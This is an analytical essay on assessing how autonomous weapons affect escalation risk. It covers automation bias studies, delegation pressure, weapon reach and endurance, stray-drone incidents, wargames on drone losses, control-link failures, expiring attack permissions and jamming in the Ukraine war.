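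Jeffrey Ding questions how much a better culture would have helped. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he traces the Patriot's computer malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. He does not deny that people made mistakes, but he thinks choices made years earlier shaped the mistakes they could make. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. If they are right, an assessor who looks only at a crew's training will miss much of the problem.

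The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification for its own wrong one. They treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Ding counts the *Vincennes* among the accidents to which software contributed. Both explanations can be true, since a system can contain the right information but present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

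A crew may also fire wrongly without being biased towards or against the machine. Suppose a captain considers losing the ship nine times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft. The captain should then fire whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 10%, even though most aircraft shot down near that threshold would be innocent. More time helps mainly by letting the crew gather evidence that changes their estimate of that chance. The threshold should also depend on the political situation. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a wrong shot might start a war. If the captain therefore considers a wrong shot as bad as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 50%.

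Advice to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but would have been wrong aboard the *Vincennes*. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines both cases along with two later ones, the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

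Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had been extensively tested.

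In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a model to estimate that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%. An assessor needs this second pair of figures because they estimate how often a person fails to catch the machine's mistake.

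The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made almost no difference.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, and they say the count included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with AI advice). That total therefore seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

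The cadets' lower rate of automation bias looks more reliable. They had more experience of AI and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. The difference in bias persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the experiment cannot show that West Point's training produced it. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, which is very different from being in a crew that believes a missile is coming.

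The experiment's bigger limitation for autonomous weapons is that it tested only errors of commission. Every participant who could revise an answer had just received advice and a prompt to reconsider. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may get no prompt, and has to notice the mistake after hours in which nothing went wrong.

### The pressure to delegate

If people are slow and sometimes miss errors even when they have time, a military may conclude that it should leave them no time to intervene at all. Fear that an enemy will do so first adds to the temptation. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", as AFP reported in *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016). He added that the Americans would then have to decide how best to compete.

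According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work said at the same event that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to machines, and would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He thought authoritarian governments might find autonomous weapons more attractive because the weapons would concentrate power in the hands of a few leaders. A few months later, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, said he feared that others would have comparable autonomy and be "much more ruthless about how they employ it" (Breaking Defense, 2016).

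Rivals may delegate decisions to machines even if neither wants to remove people. Suppose each of two rivals would keep a person in control if it could be sure the other was doing the same, but would rather delegate than be the slower side in a war. Both could keep human control or both could delegate, depending on what each expects the other to do. Reassurance would help, but it is hard to provide. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is hard to demonstrate before a crisis because it resides in software. They are discussing threats of automatic retaliation, but promises of restraint face the same difficulty. An inspector might see a Patriot battery in manual mode, but its crew could change the mode after the inspector left.

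Some states feel this pressure more than others. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country that doubts its second-strike capability to accept more risk from automation than one that feels secure, because it has more to lose by reacting late. By the same reasoning, a conventional force that could lose most of its aircraft or ships in the first hour will probably feel more pressure than one that could withstand the attack.

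A decade after Work's remarks, Kahn and colleagues write that the United States still has a policy of human oversight over the use of force, but uses AI to speed up the steps before the decision. They cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven system gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. Competitive pressure to speed up these earlier steps leaves the decision with a person, but it also makes that person the slowest part of the process, which may strengthen the case for removing them later.

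### How automation can buy time

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that automation could instead give people more time for judgement by shortening the steps that use up the rest of the available time. In the ship example, software that cut detection and classification from 12 seconds to four would increase the crew's decision time against the faster missile from about five seconds to 13.

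Horowitz and colleagues think national leaders could gain in a similar way. Software that quickly sorts through satellite and sensor data could show leaders that no surprise attack is under way, and a rival who knew they had it would have less to gain from attempting one. Leaders can also wait longer before giving orders if the orders are transmitted faster. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia reportedly stopped aiming missiles at each other in peacetime, but each could restore its targets within 10 seconds. Horowitz and colleagues believe this speed helped leaders feel comfortable with the arrangement. According to former Soviet officers, the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter was meant to make retaliation certain so that leaders would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

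The same examples show how a time-saving system can introduce a new danger. Russian missiles would reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically if someone launched them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit the United States. Shortening the launch process also leaves people fewer chances to stop a mistake.

More information does not always calm leaders. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to warn the Soviet leadership when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears during the war scare of 1983. A modern system would have a related weakness, since nobody has data on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its users might come to trust it because it worked well during years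 of peace, even though it had never been tested on the event it was built to detect.

### Which effect dominates

An assessor can start by identifying which step the automation shortens or replaces. Automatic detection, classification and transmission give people more time to decide, provided that the results are reliable. Automatic target selection without a person's approval removes people's time to decide, or leaves them only a chance to veto the attack. Under time pressure, a veto is weaker than an approval because a supervised autonomous weapon attacks if its operator runs out of time, while a semi-autonomous weapon does not.

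The assessor then needs to find out how the saved time is used. Before the Iran war, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders could use such a gain to examine each target for longer. In the Iran war, the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period, which suggests that it used much of the gain to attack more targets. If a new system is meant to allow more strikes per hour with the same staff, it is unlikely to give anyone more time to think.

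The rival's response can also reverse the result. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation that speeds up actions could be beneficial when one side adopts it and harmful when both do. Suppose the ship's better software raises the crew's time against the slower missile from 55 seconds to 63, and the rival responds by buying the faster missile. The crew now has 13 seconds, which is more than it would have had without the new software but far less than the original 55. Two automated forces reacting to each other could cut the time further. The assessor should therefore calculate the time budget for both sides, before and after a plausible response, because a weapon may give its owner more time by leaving the opponent less.

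How a government will use extra warning time depends partly on what it fears most. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may respond to an earlier warning by launching earlier. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. The same warning software could therefore give American officials more time to decide while increasing the pressure on Chinese officials to act.

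For a particular weapon, much depends on whether its crew can intervene within the calculated time. The developer's estimate of an average reaction is a poor guide, because accidents come from the slow responses. Testers would learn more by inserting false targets into long, otherwise uneventful exercises without warning the crew, and timing each intervention from the start of the fault until the weapon carries out the command. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of interventions would be fast enough, they would need 59 such trials with no late or missed interventions.

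## Where the weapon can go and for how long

A slow weapon can travel a long way if it keeps moving for long enough. An undersea vehicle moving at 5 km/h covers 3,600 km in 30 days, while a missile flying at 900 metres per second for four minutes covers 216 km. The missile is about 650 times as fast, but the vehicle goes nearly 17 times as far. The vehicle could also encounter another party's forces on any day of that month.

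### Reach, endurance and freedom to search

Reach is how far a weapon can get from its launch point. The undersea vehicle can reach 3,600 km on a one-way mission, but only 1,800 km if it must return. Endurance is separate from reach, because the vehicle can also spend its 30 days waiting in one place. Freedom to search is how far from a route or aim point set by a person the weapon may look for targets. A cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 km with no freedom to search, while a Harpy has a great deal.

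Long endurance also makes a weapon harder to find again. If operators lose track of the undersea vehicle for a day, it could be anywhere within 120 km, an area of about 45,000 square kilometres. After 30 days that area is 900 times larger, about 41 million square kilometres, ignoring coastlines. The area the vehicle can search grows only 30-fold over the same period, from 240 to 7,200 square kilometres if it scans a strip 2 km wide.

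A weapon that no longer obeys commands can disrupt shipping without attacking anything. Scharre compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog, and credits the UN researcher John Borrie with the idea that such weapons could amount to "accidental mining" over a wide area. Ships would have to avoid the area until they knew that the weapon had stopped working.

### Fixed, ship-mounted and free-ranging weapons

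| | Fixed | Ship-mounted | Free-ranging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | A gun guarding an airbase | Phalanx | A loitering munition, armed drone or undersea vehicle |
| What it can meet | Whatever comes within range of one known site | Whatever comes within range of the ship, wherever the ship sails | Anything on its route or in its search area |
| Whose territory it can enter | Nobody's, though its shots can cross a border | Waters the captain decides to enter | Any territory within reach, by design or by error |
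| How long conditions can change before a person reassesses | Minutes or hours, if a crew is on watch | Minutes or hours, if a crew is on watch | Up to the weapon's whole endurance |

Most autonomous weapons in service belong in the first two columns. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) reports that at least 30 countries have supervised defences of this type, which protect fixed sites or vehicles with people on board. Altmann and Sauer expect newer weapons to operate in open, constantly changing environments.

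The last row of the table matters because an order that was sensible at launch can become wrong during the mission. A ceasefire may begin, or a neutral fleet may arrive. Suppose the chance of such a change is 2% a day. The chance that it happens during the mission is then about 0.2% for a munition that flies for two and a half hours, 2% for a drone that flies for 24 hours, and about 45% for the undersea vehicle on its 30-day mission. The real daily chance depends on the crisis and is likely to be highest when governments are negotiating.

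### Crossing a border by mistake

A free-ranging weapon can cross a border because its navigation fails, because wind or currents carry it off course, or because someone entered the wrong limits. The distance it should keep from the border is roughly:

**Margin = navigation error + speed × intervention time**

A drone flying at 200 km/h, with a navigation error of 1 km and operators who need 15 minutes to notice and correct a wrong course, should stay about 51 km away. The undersea vehicle is 40 times slower, but if its operators hear from it once a day, it can travel 120 km before they correct its course. A navigation error of 0.5% of the distance travelled would add 18 km by the end of the mission. It therefore needs a margin of about 138 km, nearly three times the drone's.

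A stray drone can involve several states in one night. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, returned to Lithuania and then flew on to Latvia. NATO jets found it near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to destroy it, and pieces of a missile that missed fell in northern Lithuania. Officials did not know what type of drone it was, but one thought it might have gone astray during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia.

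An autonomous weapon on the same course could have done more damage. If a drone with a preset target goes off course, it will usually crash or hit whatever is below it. An autonomous weapon may keep searching and attack things that match its target description in the country it has strayed into.

An autonomous weapon may also meet the forces of a state outside the conflict without crossing any border. Weapons usually recognise a type of object, and several countries may own the same type. Russia, China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam all operate Kilo-class submarines, and Greece, a NATO member, owns Russian-made S-300 air-defence radars. A weapon that identifies a Kilo-class submarine correctly may still sink one that belongs to a neutral country. An assessor should therefore ask who else owns the equipment on the target list, and whether any of theirs could be in the search area.

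### Armed patrols before a war

Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because the munition cannot come back. But if a drone can return to base, commanders can send it on patrol before any fighting has started. Scharre argues that sending a fully autonomous drone on such a patrol would delegate to it the choice of target and potentially also "the decision to initiate hostilities itself".

He thinks countries may avoid such patrols in peacetime but could well use them when tension is high. The drone could react fast, cope with jamming, and go where it is too dangerous to send a crew. These are good military reasons to use it, but they are strongest when an unwanted shot would do the most harm.

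Repeated encounters add to the risk. If a drone on patrol meets a rival's forces ten times a day for two weeks, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking in each encounter, it has about a 13% chance of firing at least once. This can happen without a malfunction, since the drone may identify its target correctly and still be wrong to attack.

An armed patrol can also alarm the other side without firing. A drone flying at 800 km/h needs 75 minutes to reach a target 1,000 km from its base, but seven and a half minutes if it is already circling 100 km from the target. Long endurance lets a force keep drones that close for days. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) warns that deploying autonomous weapons in a crisis would make a rival fear a sudden, possibly decisive attack, giving it a reason to strike first.

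Endurance can also calm a crisis, at least when the drones are unarmed. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that drones stabilise crises by revealing an opponent's mobilisation early enough to deter it. A surveillance drone can do this without weapons, so the argument does little to support an armed autonomous patrol.

### Approaching missile submarines and other nuclear forces

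British Pugwash (2016) points out that an attacker who has located a British missile submarine could destroy it at the same time as striking other targets. Britain always keeps at least one of its four missile submarines on patrol. If only one is at sea, an attacker who finds it may not need to find any others.

Large numbers of cheap search vehicles might make this easier. Suppose a submarine is somewhere within one million square kilometres, and each search vehicle moves at 5 km/h and can detect it from up to 5 km away. One vehicle searches 1,200 square kilometres a day. A hundred vehicles searching at random would have about a 97% chance of detecting the submarine at least once in 30 days.

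A single detection is of limited use in a first strike, because a submarine travelling at 10 km/h would leave the vehicle behind and six hours later could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. The detection range is also an assumption, and halving it would halve the area each vehicle searches. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, doubts that sensor networks will simply make the ocean transparent, because someone would have to run a huge network, process its data and then carry out the strikes. He adds that any meaningful threat to nuclear stability would still have outsized effects. A state that fears its submarines will be found may react long before the search works reliably.

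An armed vehicle could also sink a missile submarine by mistake. In a conventional war, a navy might send autonomous weapons to attack the enemy submarines that threaten its ships. A weapon that could not tell these from missile submarines might destroy part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent, and the enemy might conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

Similar confusion is possible on land. RAND imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO would see the strikes as part of a conventional campaign to expel an invading army, but Moscow might see them as the start of an attack on the networks that its nuclear forces also use, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still could. This inadvertent escalation could happen even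 if every weapon hit its intended target.

Autonomous weapons are therefore not always safe to use in places with few civilians. CNAS expects militaries to introduce them first in places such as the deep sea, where there are hardly any civilians to harm, but notes that weapons there could be "quite troubling" for strategic stability. An empty ocean that looks like an easy case in a legal review may be among the hardest when assessing the risk of escalation.

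### Whether fixed defences are stabilising

Fixed defences may seem stabilising because they cannot cross a border or search for a submarine. Kallenborn offers some support for this view. Defensive weapons do not need to move and can operate on ground their owners know, so they are probably cheaper than offensive ones, and defenders could deploy more of them. Defenders can also alter their surroundings to confuse an attacker's machines.

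But he also notes that a defensive weapon can protect an invading army from counter-attack. The Phalanx gun, for example, stops anti-ship missiles. As Leys notes, states use these missiles, among other weapons, to keep foreign navies away, so the gun makes it safer for a ship to approach another country's coast.

Fixed defences can also make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and its rival has 20 interceptors that never miss. If the country fires all its missiles, 80 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 80 of them, the interceptors can stop the remaining 20. Real interceptors do miss, but the country with the missiles may not want to rely on that. RAND expects Moscow to apply this reasoning to American autonomous weapons, seeing them as additions to a conventional strike force already backed by missile defences.

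A fixed launcher may also fire a missile that lands in another country. On 15 November 2022 an S-300 air-defence missile came down in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two farm workers. Ukrainian officials and many news organisations first suggested that it was Russian, a claim that could have drawn NATO into the war (The Blaze, *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies*, 2026). Western governments concluded that Ukraine had probably fired it at an incoming Russian missile.

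Fixed defences reduce the risk of accidental escalation because they meet fewer unexpected objects and have people nearby who can switch them off. Whether they reduce the incentive to attack depends on what they protect. A battery that guards a city or a second-strike force gives its owner less reason to rush into an attack, while one that covers troops massing at a border may help them invade. Many defences described as fixed are mounted on trailers, so an assessor should check whether the owner could move them forward with an advancing army.

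### How states have responded to lost machines

In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea as a US survey ship was about to recover it. The unarmed glider measured water conditions and steered itself along a programmed route. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

The Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 was remotely piloted. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not lead to war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board but chose not to. If so, Iran picked the target it expected to provoke less anger.

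In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper, another remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published video from the drone and soon resumed its surveillance flights.

US drone losses became routine during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. A US official said in July that Iran had shot down 30 Reapers, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran downed at least two American drones in recent days* reports a September count by the Congressional Budget Office of at least 24, worth about $720 million. These losses are weak evidence about how crises begin, because the two countries were already fighting.

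### How states have responded to strays

When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, allied jets shot down four of them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026). NATO countries had been reluctant to fire at such drones for fear of escalation. Western officials suspect that Russia sent some drones across borders deliberately and that others went off course.

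Restraint weakened further in 2026. On 29 May a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. Eight weeks later a Romanian F-16 shot down a Shahed-type drone, and Romanian forces destroyed three more in the following weeks. This change followed both the injuries and more than 40 incursions that Romania recorded in the first half of the year.

Drones from a friendly country strayed into the Baltic states. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia that was probably Ukrainian and had probably gone off course because of Russian jamming. Ukraine's defence minister apologised by telephone (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). Earlier strays had hit an Estonian power station and damaged four tanks at a Latvian oil storage site. Latvia's defence minister lost office in the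 dispute over stray drones, which then helped bring down the prime minister, according to ETV Bharat's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026), but Latvia and Ukraine did not fight each other.

The Baltic governments would probably have responded much more harshly if a rival had hit a power station. They knew that Ukraine was aiming at Russia and meant them no harm, and Kyiv admitted the mistake quickly. The owner of an autonomous weapon that strays into a hostile neighbour's territory cannot count on either advantage.

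The drones that strayed into NATO countries were mostly one-way types that fly to coordinates a person enters before launch. They are neither remotely piloted, like a Reaper, nor autonomous weapons as defined here. No machine is known to have chosen whom to attack in any of these incidents. The incidents are useful evidence of how governments react when a machine is lost or strays, and of how quickly they can identify its owner, but not of how a government would react if a machine had selected and killed its soldiers.

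### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Real incidents are hard to compare because they differ in many ways, but Lin-Greenberg begins with two that look unusually similar. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Even in this pair, Russia might have reacted to the second shootdown partly because it followed the first.

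He therefore ran seven wargames with 28 people with military experience, divided into teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. He randomly assigned four teams to a version in which the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three to one in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died.

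None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35.

The discussions help explain the difference. People who had lost a drone joked about it ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams that had lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, which risked further fighting.

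The teams that lost a drone still responded, with measures such as a diplomatic protest or a show of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team moved later flights away from the border. Another decided to send fighters to escort its drones and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. That plan could make the next incident much more dangerous, because it would put pilots within range of the same missiles.

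The two versions of the games differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Four people died in the crewed version and nobody died in the drone version, and an MC-12 costs about $17 million, compared with just over $4 million for a Predator. To address the difference in deaths, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. He varied whether the crewed aircraft's pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

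All the participants were on the American side, and no opposing team responded to their decisions. Senior politicians, who would decide on a real strike, might also think more about public opinion than the participants did. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses continue, particularly in a country with few drones. Still, his results are good evidence that the response to the loss of a single unarmed American drone would be milder.

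### Cheap losses and risk-taking

If the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation, both sides may become less careful. One may send drones where it would not send a pilot, and the other may shoot at them more readily. Lin-Greenberg accepts both points. *Wargame of Drones* (2018), an earlier version of his study, argues that drones make the use of force more frequent but limit escalation during crises. The published article adds that players in another of his wargames were more prone to shoot down a rival's drones. He later wrote that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Space Daily reports.

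The overall effect on the risk of escalation depends on how many more incidents there are. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 30% chance of leading to serious fighting and the loss of a drone has a 5% chance. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones then reduces the risk unless losses become more than six times as frequent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but an assessor can ask whether a planned deployment would increase the number of confrontations by a larger factor than it reduces the danger of each.

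During a ceasefire in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have shot down a Reaper drone and fired at a second drone and a crewed F-35, all on the same day, according to The Whistler's *Iran Claims Shootdown Of U.S. Drone In Its Airspace*. This fits the view that states readily shoot at drones, but it does not show that they spare crewed aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg's results may be less reassuring for autonomous weapons than for surveillance drones. His teams were deciding how to respond to the loss of their own machine. If an autonomous weapon on patrol shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake, the other side has lost people, much like the three teams that all recommended strikes. The games did not test whether teams would respond differently if they learned that a machine had made the decision to fire. For an armed patrol, the assessor should therefore look mainly at how many people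 the weapon could kill, and treat how little its owner would lose if it were destroyed as a reason the owner might take the risk.

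## Whether operators can still reach the weapon

A drone that drifts towards a border is less dangerous if its operators can call it back. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in its surroundings and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Operators who lose contact keep only the ability to predict. Scharre compares them to people who leave a thermostat running and find out whether it worked only when they get home.

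### Four kinds of contact

| Contact | Example | What operators can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | A drone that streams video to its pilot | Approve or veto each attack, change the target, recall the drone |
| Delayed | An undersea vehicle that exchanges messages by sound | Approve an attack on a target that will stay put, veto an attack if the vehicle waits long enough, recall it after a delay |
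| Intermittent | An undersea vehicle that surfaces every 12 hours | Update its orders, recall it and learn what it has done, but only when it surfaces |
| Absent | A munition without a radio | Choose its targets and search area before launch, and perhaps learn afterwards what it hit |

When contact is delayed, an operator's veto works only if the weapon waits long enough to receive it. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an acoustic message takes a minute to reach an underwater vehicle 90 km away. If the vehicle reports a target and its operator takes 30 seconds to object, the veto arrives two and a half minutes after the vehicle sends its report, too late to stop a vehicle that waits only two minutes before firing.

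When contact is intermittent, most of the delay comes from waiting for the next contact. An order to a vehicle that surfaces every 12 hours takes six hours to arrive on average. If half of its attempts to make contact fail, the average rises to 18 hours.

Some links work in only one direction. Navies broadcast very-low-frequency radio signals that a submarine can receive a few metres below the surface without transmitting. An uncrewed vehicle with a suitable aerial could receive a recall order the same way, but its operators would not know whether it had obeyed or what it had already attacked.

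### Why links fail

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming gets easier as the weapon gets farther from its operator, because the operator's signal is about 400 times weaker at 20 km than at 1 km, while the jammer may be right beside the target.

Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth also block radio. Over flat ground, a drone 20 km from an operator whose aerial is five metres above the ground loses direct contact when it drops below about seven metres. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres of the surface.

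A weapon's own movement can also break the link. The Ukrainian Hornet attack drone communicates through a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Steep dives and sharp turns can point the terminal's antenna away from the satellites, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Relying on a company's network is also risky. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* reported that Starlink outages were endangering Ukraine's recent gains against Russia's fastest drones.

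Operators sometimes cut the link themselves, because an enemy can locate a transmitter and attack it.

Several of these failures are most likely near the target, where jamming is often strongest and the drone descends. Even if a link works 95% of the time overall, an assessor should ask how often it works during the last minute of an attack.

### What the weapon does after link loss

Someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

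| Behaviour | Military cost | Escalation risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to base | The enemy can end the mission by jamming | Low, if the weapon can navigate without the link |
| Wait for contact | The weapon uses fuel and is easier to shoot down | Moderate, because it stays armed and close to the other side |
| Disarm, land or self-destruct | The owner loses the mission and perhaps the weapon | Low, though wreckage may fall on someone else's territory |
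| Finish an approved attack | Very little | Limited to one target, but higher if the approval is old |
| Search for new targets | None, unless it attacks the wrong ones | Highest, because nobody can approve or stop its attacks |

An enemy may be able to exploit even a weapon that returns to base when it loses its control link. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that had come down almost intact on its territory. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the control link, which made the drone head home on autopilot, and had then fed it false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, a weapon that returns on its own needs a means of navigation that an enemy cannot easily falsify.

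When a weapon loses contact with its operators, finishing an approved attack is reasonable if the approval is a few seconds old. But a drone takes 80 minutes to fly 200 km at 150 km/h, and in that time a bus may have parked beside the approved fuel depot or a ceasefire may have begun. If the weapon instead searches for new targets, which US policy rules out for semi-autonomous weapons, it becomes autonomous just when nobody can watch it.

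A weapon can also go through several of these behaviours in turn. A patrol drone might circle for ten minutes in case contact returns, then fly home, and disarm itself if it runs short of fuel on the way.

### Stop commands and permission that expires

If the communications link is down, an operator who realises that a drone is attacking the wrong vehicles cannot stop it, and the drone will continue until it runs out of missiles or fuel.

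A weapon can instead be given permission to attack that expires unless its operators keep renewing it over the link. The permission runs out if the operators choose to stop renewing it or if the link fails, and the weapon may then no longer attack. Trains use the same principle in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

The difficulty is deciding how long a permission should last. The faulty drone from the damage estimate carries four missiles and mistakes 20 objects an hour for targets. Suppose its operators renew the permission continuously while the link works, and outages last ten minutes on average, with many short and a few long.

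| Permission lasts | Outages that disarm the drone | Wrong attacks possible after link loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 55% | About 2 |
| 12 minutes | 30% | About 4 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | About 4 |

Extending the permission from 12 minutes to 30 hardly increases the number of wrong attacks this drone makes, but it would give a drone without the fault 18 more minutes when it could break a ceasefire.

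An enemy can jam communications for much longer than ten minutes, so a force that relies on short-lived permissions gives its enemy a way to disable its weapons. This is a serious disadvantage in wartime. It matters less during a patrol before fighting has started, because the drone can resume its mission when contact returns.

The timer has to be separate from the targeting software, or one fault could disable both. A person also has to decide on each renewal, or at least be on duty to stop renewals. If a computer at the base renews permissions automatically, the weapons will keep fighting after a ceasefire until someone remembers to turn off the renewals. Letting a permission expire also cannot recall a missile that the drone has already fired.

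### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what armies do when they keep losing contact with their weapons. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, hit only 30–50% of their targets. New pilots could hit as few as 10%, and jamming was the main problem, according to the report in The Christian Science Monitor.

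Both armies tried to solve the problem with software. A pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps steering towards that image if the link drops. Russia introduced this on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a study for the Institute for the Study of War. Early results were poor. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

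In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer told Stepanenko's institute or its sources much the same about his own side's drones. He said the technology was still "raw" and small drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 25 seconds. The software therefore helps only if the link lasts until shortly before impact, but Russian jammers along the front line were making it hard to keep contact from launch onwards.

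A fibre-optic cable solved that problem more simply. The drone unrolls a thin glass fibre that carries its video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian forces began causing Ukraine serious trouble with these drones in mid-2024. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard has mostly responded to jamming with a more robust link rather than with less human control. But the fibre can break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

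At longer ranges, armies depend more on software. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and said he could "absolutely" not have done it without onboard guidance. By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones could finish an attack after losing the link to their operators, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment whom HuffPost quotes.

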